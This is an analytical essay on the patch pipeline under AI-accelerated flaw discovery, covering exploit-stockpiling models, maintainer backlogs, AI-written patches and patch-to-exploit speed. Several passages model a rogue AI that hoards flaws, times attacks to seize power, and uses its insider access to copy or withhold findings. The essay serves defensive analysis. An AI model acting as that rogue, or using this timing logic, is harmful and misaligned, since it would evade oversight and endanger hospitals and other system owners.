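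The value of an attack, which Axelrod and Iliev call the stakes, changes from year to year. In their simplest example it follows the roll of a die, from 1 to 6. The holder knows this year's stakes but not next year's, and sets a threshold *T*, attacking only when the stakes are at least that high. A low threshold allows more attacks, while a high one saves the flaw for important occasions. The value of the flaw to its holder is

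V = *q* × G ÷ [(1 − *wP*) + *q* × *w* × (*P* − *S*)]

where *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average value of the stakes when they do. The discount factor *w* is 0.9, meaning that a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.

For a flaw with a Persistence of 80% and a Stealth of 40%, the best threshold is 3. The holder then attacks in four years out of six for an average gain of 4.5, and the flaw is worth 5.77. Attacking at every opportunity reduces its value to 5.47. Waiting for a 5 or 6 reduces it to 4.58, because someone may fix the flaw first.

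The table shows how the best policy changes with Persistence if using a flaw halves its chance of lasting another year.

| Chance that an unused flaw lasts a year | Best threshold | Value of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7.69 |
| 80% | 3 | 5.77 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.52 |
| 20% | 1 (attack at once) | 3.85 |

Persistence is the chance that a flaw left unused this year will still work next year. Axelrod and Iliev put it close to 100%, because the best figures available at the time suggested that others rediscovered only 3% to 5% of browser flaws over three years. In their model, the holder of such a flaw should attack in about half of all years. If AI scanning lowered Persistence to 50%, the holder should attack in five years out of six. Faster patching makes each flaw less valuable and gives its holder a reason to use it sooner.

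The pressure to attack early is even greater when an attack combines several flaws. If each of four flaws has an 80% chance of lasting the year, independently of the others, the chance that all four last is only 41%. Axelrod and Iliev think that Stuxnet's makers were pushed to use it early because it relied on four zero-days.

High Stealth also favours early use, because the holder can expect to use the flaw again. Stakes that vary widely over time favour waiting. A criminal who steals credit card numbers can expect roughly the same profit in any year, so under the model the best choice is to attack immediately. A rogue AI that plans to seize power has more reason to wait, because a failed attempt could expose it and a successful one might be worth far more once the AI controls more computers or factories.

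Suppose the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. Under the formula, the holder should wait for stakes of at least 8 if Persistence is 80%, but only for stakes of at least 2 if it is 20%. Even a patient rogue holder should therefore act earlier when defenders patch quickly.

The model leaves out how defenders react, which Axelrod and Iliev suggested as a subject for later work. It also treats each attack separately. A rogue with 100 flaws could use a few and save the rest, so it would have less reason to hurry. But using even one is risky, because defenders who catch the exploit can have their own models search for similar flaws the same day.

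An early attack may help defenders by exposing a rogue that is still weak, before it gathers more resources, but it also comes while many machines are unpatched. Defenders should be careful about announcing their plans. If a government said it would begin scanning all hospital software next month, anyone holding a flaw in that software would know to use it before then.

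## From report to repair: triage and the capacity of maintainers

When a lawful AI finds a flaw that a rogue AI is hoarding, the flaw remains just as useful to the rogue AI until a maintainer releases a patch. Maintainers have not yet released patches for most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. The table tracks flaws of every severity found in about twelve months of searching, using data from the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 November.

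| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, with no outside check | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

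Six outside firms try to reproduce each candidate they receive, judge how serious it is and write the report. By November they had reviewed about one candidate in six. They found that 94.2% of these were real, but they had reported fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of the rest, and many others were waiting because nobody had had time to report them.

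The 3,225 direct reports make up 63% of the total. Anthropic sent some of them because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. They may include false alarms, and the 94.2% figure does not apply to them.

On 22 May the dashboard had shown 1,596 reports and 97 patches. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives the same figures. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws, or about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if they received no new reports.

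The gap was probably a little wider for maintainers, because they also had to read duplicate reports that the November totals leave out. Anthropic removed the duplicates from those totals after discovering that many of its reported findings repeated one another (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

### Why the patched count is too low

The real number of patches is higher than 629 because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the change by searching the code with Claude. In its May update, the company said the count was also low because most reports were recent, so maintainers were still within the 90 days its disclosure policy allows, and because many maintainers had too much work.

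The first of these reasons no longer explains much. By 20 August, the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws in that early group, which is very unlikely, they would cover only 39% of it. Overload is the better explanation for most of the shortfall.

Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws counted in the May figures had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

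Later releases address some of this. By November the dashboard listed nearly 100 public CVE records, including flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel, and anyone can check these against the projects' own notices. The low patch rate also looks less unusual next to the results that Lbath and colleagues collected from other programmes.

| How reports reached the maintainers | Programme | Share fixed |
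|---|---|---|
| Through the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service | 71% within 90 days |
| A few carefully checked reports | Project Zero, a Google research team | 93% |
| A few carefully checked reports | Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 94% |
| A few carefully checked reports | FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel | 26% within 90 days |
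| In bulk | Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, after a firm's review | 25% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW, an AI agent | 12% |

The syzbot figures come from 2019 to 2023 and involve no language model, so maintainers already left most bulk reports unfixed before AI began producing them. Anthropic's reviewed reports did five times as well as its direct ones. Outside review probably helps, though Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in the severity and age of the bugs they report.

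Schneier's other doubts remain unresolved. Outsiders cannot examine thousands of findings whose details are still secret, and the dashboard includes no comparison with rival models on the same code.

### When a backlog grows without limit

A backlog grows whenever flaws arrive faster than people repair them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, turned this into a mathematical model of a company's computer systems. In slightly simplified notation, the number of flaws that join the queue in each period is

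*a* = θ × *k* × λ × *U*

where *U* is the number of undiscovered flaws, λ is the share of them that people would find without AI, *k* is the factor by which AI speeds up the search, and θ is the share of finds that are real and worth fixing. Staff can repair at most μ flaws per period. The backlog stays bounded only if the long-run average of *a* is below the long-run average of μ. Over a short period in which *U* hardly changes, the backlog starts to grow once *k* exceeds μ ÷ (θλ*U*).

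Suppose a project contains 600 old flaws, people find 1% of them a month, every find is real, and the maintainers can repair 10 a month. The maintainers receive six reports each month and keep up. The critical value of *k* is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, so an AI that doubles the speed of the search creates a backlog.

That backlog need not grow forever, because each find leaves fewer flaws to discover. Faghani distinguishes the temporary surge of finds in old code from the permanent flow of flaws in new code. In the long run, people cannot find flaws faster than programmers add them, however fast they search. So a backlog grows without limit only if programmers add flaws worth fixing faster than maintainers can repair them.

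A temporary backlog can last for years. If programmers add 5 flaws a month to the same project and AI finds everything within six months, 570 flaws are then waiting to be fixed. The backlog shrinks by 5 a month after that and takes nine and a half years to clear. If the maintainers can fix twice as many flaws a month, 510 are waiting after six months, and the backlog clears in less than three more years.

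Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with AI multiplying the speed of discovery by up to ten. Backlogs and break-ins both increased as discovery accelerated. Triage also gets worse in the model when more flaws arrive than staff can assess, because serious flaws wait behind trivial ones and attackers have more time to use them.

Faghani then tested two remedies on a network with a few heavily connected hubs, with discovery at eight times its normal speed. One was doubling repair capacity. The other was segmentation, which divides a network to make it harder for an intruder to move through.

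| Remedy | Average backlog per system | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Double repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Faghani concludes that segmentation can reduce the spread of attacks in such networks more than faster repair does. In these results, however, doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score much more than segmentation did.

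Faghani acknowledges that all the data are synthetic. The model is also limited because only discovered flaws add to the danger. In the model, a system with a hundred undiscovered flaws is safe until a defender finds one, so faster discovery increases risk partly because of how the model is built. That assumption makes sense if attackers learn of flaws from defenders' lists, but it is wrong for a rogue AI that already knows about the flaws, because the systems were in danger before any defender looked.

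### Why repair times have not lengthened

If maintainers are overloaded, repairs should be taking longer, but Lbath and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to produce a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

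Google's Chrome team has become slightly faster at fixing vulnerabilities reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that credited an AI system, it was 16 to 26 days.

A backlog can grow while the median repair time stays stable, because the median counts only repaired flaws. In May Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview. By then they had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them, so the average left out the other 86%.

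The figures also describe different kinds of maintainers. Google pays a Chrome security team that knows the code and can release a fix when it is ready. None of the advisories in the Zero Day Initiative sample credited an AI system, so the sample does not show how vendors handle large numbers of reports from AI systems.

Companies that search their own code are fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March update and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview. Users of Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says these users patched faster than open-source projects largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers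 and coordinated disclosure.

How long a stockpiled flaw lasts after lawful finders report it therefore depends heavily on who maintains the software. It might last a few weeks in a major browser but could last for years in a small library maintained by one volunteer.

### Too many reports for volunteers

Curl is a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. According to Lbath and colleagues, only about 5% of the security reports it received in 2025 were valid. Many of the reports were what maintainers call AI slop, plausible text about flaws that do not exist. Early in 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, stopped paying rewards for reports and left HackerOne, a platform for submitting them. The project returned to HackerOne a month later, according to Help Net Security.

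By October the slop had mostly disappeared, but the workload remained. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a steady stream of well-written, technically accurate reports that often misclassified ordinary bugs as security flaws. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance.

Other projects have had similar trouble. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reported that Linux maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed" as CVE records reached 2,000 per kernel release. A Linux Foundation survey found that AI slop hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers worried most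 about burnout, according to Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

In July more than 700 people registered for a forum on AI and vulnerability reports. Participants identified triage as the main bottleneck, according to the CVE Program's summary (2026). They also warned that false reports now often look as professional as true ones, so readers can no longer quickly screen them out for poor writing. Automation had helped researchers more than it had helped open-source maintainers, who reported little reduction in manual work.

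Several organisations have responded by paying for fewer reports. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its reward programme for open-source software, because it was receiving more automated submissions and the "vast majority" were invalid. It promised an update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in shared open-source software, also paused payments. HackerOne said that the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them had shifted, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

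Cutting rewards discourages good researchers as well as slop. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that he could not see himself continuing to send high-quality research to some programmes he had supported for a decade. If a researcher stops reporting, someone stockpiling a flaw may be able to keep using it. Anthropic faces a related trade-off because maintainers have asked it to slow down. Slower reporting gives them time to repair the worst flaws properly, but it leaves Anthropic holding more confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported.

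### Sending a patch with the report

When Linus Torvalds complained about duplicate reports in May, he also asked people who find a bug with AI to "create a patch too". Many of the forum's speakers agreed. A patch shows the maintainer where the finder thinks the mistake is, and a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards gives some evidence that the flaw is real and the patch fixes it.

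Including a patch with each report would probably save maintainers less time than expected. Stenberg says that curl's developers can usually write the fix quickly once they confirm a flaw. If assessing a report takes eight hours and fixing the flaw takes two, a perfect patch that needed no review would let the same people handle only 25% more reports. Patches would help more in projects where repairs are difficult.

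Filtering reports before they reach the maintainer saves more of this time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot run by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The finder then does the checking, and in this case has far more money than the maintainers. The finder also holds thousands of unsorted findings.

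### How good AI-written patches are

AI systems can write patches much faster than people can review them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between systems that find and fix flaws without human help. At the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them. Planted flaws are easier to score because the organisers know where they are, but they may not resemble mistakes that reviewers have missed for years.

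By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software. It tests its own patches before a person sees them. The number of accepted fixes does not show how many bad ones the system produced, and Lbath and colleagues note that few developers publish such figures.

Published error rates vary widely. In August the security company 1Password tested AI-written patches for difficult flaws, and according to TechRadar, the results were poor.

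| Result of the patch | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw but introduced a new security problem | 2.3% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Left the flaw exploitable and added new ways to attack | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile. The models did much better when the researchers gave them background information about the software.

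Other users have had much better results. A speaker from the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's forum that about 80% of the AI-written fixes discussed needed no human changes. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches submitted through Patch the Planet. These figures, like the low withdrawal rate at OpenAI's Defense Factory, depend on people noticing bad patches. 1Password instead looked for remaining ways to exploit each flaw.

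An incomplete patch can also draw other attackers' attention to the faulty code. A second AI can catch some of these patches. In one test cited by Lbath and colleagues, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time. If the judge were equally accurate on good and bad patches, and 51.5% of the patches it reviewed left the flaw open (1Password's failure rate), about 16% of the patches it approved would still be bad. AI review is therefore a useful filter for maintainers, but difficult flaws still need someone who understands the code.

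### Paying for repair

AI and cloud companies have started to pay some of the cost. Google, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for tools to help maintainers process reports, according to daily.dev's *stop using ai to submit bug reports says google*, a summary of press coverage. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. At least five coalitions formed within about two months in mid-2026 to speed up repairs, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and a joint project by IBM and Red Hat.

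If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports in Anthropic's own backlog took two working days to assess and repair, the work would take roughly 40 person-years and cost about $6 million, at $150,000 per person-year. Finding people who know the software is probably harder than finding the money. A newcomer has to learn the code from the same maintainer who is too busy to read the reports, and a volunteer with another job may not want to be hired.

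Funding is also uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that many projects have no reliable money for upkeep, even as AI coding tools are adding to the contributions they must review. Long-term salaries for maintainers would probably help these projects more than another scanning tool, because someone who stays for years can also judge later reports.

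### A lawful stockpile that someone could steal

Until maintainers repair these flaws, the finder holds a large collection of secret weaknesses. In November, Anthropic had 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch, and up to about 4,100 more that outside firms had confirmed but not reported. About 28,000 other candidates had not been reviewed or reported. By comparison, the private collection that RAND studied contained 207 exploits.

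Most of Anthropic's findings are less dangerous than the exploits in that collection. Many are minor, some are duplicates or false alarms, and an attacker would have to turn the rest into working exploits. But Mythos Preview has shown that AI can do that work quickly, and even a few hundred severe flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Even the NSA, which has long experience guarding secrets, lost control of EternalBlue.

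Outside the company, the six review firms also receive findings, and each maintainer receives the reports for one project. A thief who broke into a maintainer's email would learn about that project's flaws, while one who reached the company's central records could learn about flaws in hundreds of projects. A rogue AI running inside the company might not need to break in if its ordinary work gave it access to those records.

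Anthropic publishes a ledger of 7,349 entries, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash, a fixed-length code computed from a document that describes the flaw. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and check that it matches the ledger entry. Changing a single character of the document would change the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the document from the hash.

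Anthropic reveals the rest in stages. Before it notifies the maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a date. After it sends the report, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

This system protects outsiders against some kinds of dishonesty by the company. Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite a finding after committing to it, or wait for someone else to publish a flaw and then pretend that an old entry described it. If it withdraws a finding, the hash stays visible. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider who saves copies of the ledger can at least prove that an entry existed by a given date.

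The ledger does not protect against theft, because the original documents still exist on somebody's computers. A thief who copied them could compute the hashes and use the ledger to see which of the stolen flaws Anthropic had since reported. The ledger also cannot reveal a flaw that the company chose to leave out, so it would not expose an employee or a rogue model that kept a few finds for later use.

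A finder could keep its stockpile smaller by searching only as fast as maintainers can repair. If a project already has 200 reports waiting, another hundred findings give a thief more to steal and may not lead to any patch sooner. But further searching may uncover a flaw far worse than those already in the queue, and a rogue AI with a similar model could find it anyway. A reasonable compromise would be to keep searching the most important software, rank the findings by severity, write working exploits only for flaws that are about to go to a maintainer, and delete each exploit once the maintainer has confirmed the flaw. Anyone who stole the stockpile would then have to do more work to use it.

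## From repair to installed update: the patch gap

A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. Releasing the patch also makes the flaw easier to exploit on machines that still run the old code, because an attacker can compare the two versions and see which lines changed. If the maintainer of the invented image library adds a check on the size stated in each picture, anyone who reads the change can guess that a picture with a false size will break the old version. Open-source maintainers usually make such changes in public, sometimes before the new release is ready.

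A rogue AI that hoarded the flaw therefore loses the use of it only on updated machines. Its exploit still works on the others, and a second rogue AI that had never noticed the flaw can now write an exploit too.

### What slows installation

Repairs sometimes break working software, so organisations test updates before installing them widely. A fix for a memory error can change a program's timing, and a stricter check can reject files that used to open. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages and longer for embedded or regulated ones, according to an analysis by the security company Tuskira in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. SC Media's *What Microsoft’s largest Patch Tuesday update means to security teams* (2026) notes that this work falls to a few overloaded people, often outside business hours.

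Embedded devices such as the hospital scanner take even longer, because the manufacturer has to test the whole device with the patched library before releasing an update. A factory may stop its production line for maintenance only once or twice a year.

A popular library also exists in many copies. One flaw in ImageMagick, a widely used image-editing tool, can spread to 18 or more packages built from it, and somebody has to rebuild each one. The owner of a finished product may not know it contains the library. Software can propose these updates automatically. In a study cited by Lbath and colleagues, projects accepted 65% of the automated security updates to their components. Only 3% broke the build, which suggests many projects could accept such updates faster.

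Some equipment gets no updates. Microsoft planned to end them for Windows 10 in October 2025, but so many people kept using it that the company has extended support twice, now to October 2027, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). After support ends, patches for newer versions will keep revealing flaws in code that Windows 10 shares. Mass patching could therefore make abandoned machines easier to attack.

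Public bodies face most of these problems at once. Rickard Carlsson, who runs the security company Detectify, told Help Net Security that a public body's security team may know exactly what to change, but another department may own the system, or a purchase may need approval first.

### How long owners take

Microsoft's data, reported in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, show large differences between kinds of equipment.

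| Equipment | Time to patch |
|---|---|
| Windows workstations | A median of about two weeks |
| Windows servers | More than a month |
| Linux servers and macOS applications | Can exceed ten weeks |
| Network appliances | Can exceed a year |

The last row is worrying because network appliances include firewalls and the gateways staff use to log in from home. These have to be reachable from the internet, and attackers often try them first.

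Even workstations can go weeks without the latest patch. In a sample of businesses that Microsoft examined in August, fewer than half of the devices had it after two weeks, and about a quarter still lacked it after four, according to OKDiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026).

The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers were known to exploit took a median of 87 days to patch, compared with 107 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). The data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Owners seem to prioritize exploited flaws, but they patch them only about three weeks sooner.

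Other figures look better. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) cites a report by the security-testing company Synack that its customers' average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Those customers pay for regular testing, so they are probably more careful than most organisations. SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches* describes a survey of 900 organisations in which 9% said they fixed serious flaws within a day and another 74% within a week. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the measured times, and the survey's sponsor sells protection for unpatched software.

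Detectify's figures look much worse. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that, of the serious flaws still open on Detectify customers' internet-facing systems, 86% in the United States, 92% in Britain and 97% in the Nordic countries were over 90 days old. But counting open flaws on a single day exaggerates slowness because it misses most flaws that were fixed quickly. A company that finds one flaw a day, fixes 90% of them in ten days and takes 1,000 days to fix the rest would typically have 109 flaws open, 100 of them slow to fix. About 83% of the 109 would be over 90 days old. Detectify's sector figures avoid this problem by following flaws from the day it first detected them. Within 90 days, public bodies had resolved 8.3% of their serious flaws and technology companies 37.4%.

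### Software that updates itself

A browser downloads its own updates, and the user usually only has to restart it. Google, Mozilla, Brave and Microsoft recently began releasing new browser versions every two weeks, twice as often as before, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026).

Automatic updates shorten the patch gap less than one might expect. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines cited by Lbath and colleagues, half had the patch after 27 days when the software updated silently, compared with 41 days when users had to act. A program left open for weeks keeps running the old code. Silent updates also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Careful developers therefore send an update to a small share of users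 first, which leaves everyone else exposed for a little longer.

### From a patch to an exploit in an hour

Taking weeks to install a patch was tolerable when a skilled person needed days or weeks to turn it into an exploit. The Decoder reports that Himanshu Anand, a Cloudflare analyst, built a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help, using newly released patches for React, a framework for building websites. The exploit could only crash a service, which is less serious than taking control of a machine.

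In a more serious case, the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, announced in May that a critical fix was coming. Researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, watch the public code for it. They had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch appeared, according to SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*. The model got stuck once and a person had to help. One of the researchers estimated that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

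In their Anthropic study of n-days, Xiao and colleagues ran a larger test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. Without the source code, Mythos Preview produced demonstrations that crashed Windows for 18 of the flaws in under six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. It then built eight complete exploits that gave an attacker full control of the machine. The eighth was ready after 17.8 hours, and the total cost was about $15,700. Microsoft's managed update service, by contrast, takes about seven days to reach most of an organisation's computers.

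Restricting the strongest models would not restore the old delay. Lbath and colleagues note that the open-weight GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

Real attackers have also moved quickly. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that Xint published in late April, let an ordinary user take full control of almost any Linux system released since 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers and flood other sites with traffic. A patch existed, but many servers did not have it yet. The episode provides little evidence of how fast attackers can work from a patch alone, because the researchers had published a short working exploit.

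### Why the attack figures disagree

If exploits take hours to write, attacks should follow disclosure sooner than they used to. Two careful measurements disagree on whether this has happened. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck found that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change. Other companies publish figures that seem to conflict with both.

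| Source | Flaws counted | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws with confirmed exploitation | Disclosure to first confirmed attack | Median of 80 days, down from 120 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record | CVE record to CISA's listing | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| Rapid7 | 43 severe flaws newly exploited in July to September 2026 | Disclosure to exploitation | Average of 3 days, with 71% within a week |
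| Mandiant | Exploited flaws it tracked | Patch to first observed attack | Average of 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023 and about −7 in 2025 |

The first two results can both be true, because Lbath and colleagues left out every flaw that CISA listed more than 90 days after its record. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws after 1, 3, 5, 120, 150, 200 and 300 days. The median is 120 days, but with the 90-day limit only the first three flaws count, and the median is 3 days. Suppose the next year's times are the same, except that the fourth is 80 days instead of 120. The full median falls to 80 days. The limited median rises to 4 days because it now includes the fourth flaw, which wrongly suggests that attackers have become slightly slower.

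VulnCheck's figure has a different weakness. Far more flaws became public in 2026 than in earlier years, so a larger share of those available to attackers was new. That would make the typical exploited flaw younger even if attackers worked no faster. Better detection of early attacks would have a similar effect.

Rapid7's result, reported in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), covers only 43 severe flaws, 34 of which could be exploited without a password or any action by a user. Attackers would probably use flaws like these first. Mandiant's negative number means the average first attack came a week before the patch, so it largely reflects zero-days. Most of the decline Mandiant measured happened before AI was finding flaws in real software.

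The sources agree more closely on the fastest attacks. VulnCheck found that about 23% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, and Lbath and colleagues found 24% to 30% each year, with no trend. AI has not visibly increased that share. The slower attacks have probably sped up somewhat, which matters to owners who take three months to patch. Moody's found that patching exploited flaws took 87 days. VulnCheck's median time to attack used to be longer than that, at 120 days, and is now slightly shorter, at 80. The samples differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

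Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports a median of well under 24 hours from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to its "weaponization". An attacker can weaponize a flaw long before using it, so this figure is consistent with the longer times to a first attack.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

Suppose a lawful AI finds the flaw in the image library, which is used in both a browser and a hospital scanner. Total exposure here means the number of days from that discovery until a typical machine is safe. The finder takes five days to confirm and report the flaw. The browser company takes 20 days to fix it, within the range for Chrome's AI-credited reports, and a typical user has the fix two weeks later. The finder sets a deadline for publishing the details, either 90 days after the report, as Anthropic's policy allowed in May, or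 30 days. The scanner's fix depends on the volunteer maintainer, who takes all the time the deadline allows. The scanner's manufacturer and the hospital then need another year, roughly what Microsoft found for the slowest network appliances.

| Case | Days to report | Days to fix | Days to install | Total exposure | Days when the flaw is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 90-day or 30-day deadline | 5 | 20 | 14 | 39 | 14 |
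| Scanner, 90-day deadline | 5 | 90 | 365 | 460 | 365 |
| Scanner, 30-day deadline that the maintainer meets | 5 | 30 | 365 | 400 | 365 |
| Scanner, 30-day deadline that the maintainer misses by 60 days | 5 | 90 | 365 | 460 | 425 |

The choice of deadline makes no difference to the browser, because its makers finish before either deadline. For the scanner, the shorter deadline cuts the total by 60 days if the maintainer can meet it. If not, the finder publishes the details before a patch exists, and the total stays the same.

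Before a flaw is reported, only someone who has found it independently can exploit it, such as a rogue AI that has hoarded it. Between the report and the fix, anyone who steals the report can exploit it too. After the fix is released, anyone who reads the patch can also do so, including a criminal with an open-weight model. Withholding the written details for a month after the fix, as Google's Project Zero once did, would not stop attackers from learning about the flaw from the patch.

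Under the 90-day deadline, a rogue AI with no hoard could attack the scanner on 365 of the 460 days. A hoard adds only the first 95 days, plus however long the rogue had the flaw before the lawful finder noticed it. Years of earlier access could be very valuable, but a rogue that only wants to get into some hospitals can wait for the next patch. Human attackers already work this way. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026) reports Flashpoint's finding that more than 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years were n-days.

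Faster discovery gives an attacker more n-days to choose from. If two fixes a month apply to a hospital's scanner and each waits a year to be installed, about 24 n-days are open on it at any time. If AI triples the number of fixes and the hospital installs them no faster, about 72 are open. The extra 48 flaws were already in the scanner, but before the fixes were released, an attacker would have had to find them independently.

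### The cost of haste

Officials and software makers are pressing owners to install updates faster. Microsoft now recommends installing Windows updates within three days, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that in October CISA also gave federal agencies three days to deal with one exploited flaw.

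Microsoft's October update fixed a record 1,413 flaws. November's fixed 1,235, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Other counts for November are nearer 1,100, because outlets include different products. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one package, so administrators do not have to install a thousand separate patches, but they do have more changes to test at once. A hospital that cannot accept one of the changes may have to delay the whole package. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026).

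In mid-November several large systems failed within a week, and many people blamed hurried patching. The timing supports that explanation better than the causes given by the organisations and officials do. The table combines the accounts in Observer, NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* and HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*.

| Organisation | Dates | Stated cause | Link to security patching |
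|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–14 November | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Unclear, because Microsoft did not give the purpose of the fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A router, installed while a contractor replaced copper lines, flooded the network with data | None known |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | None stated |
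| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | None stated |
| NSA | 17 November | Patching after the PHP alert, according to Jay Clayton | Direct, though the agency described the work as routine maintenance |

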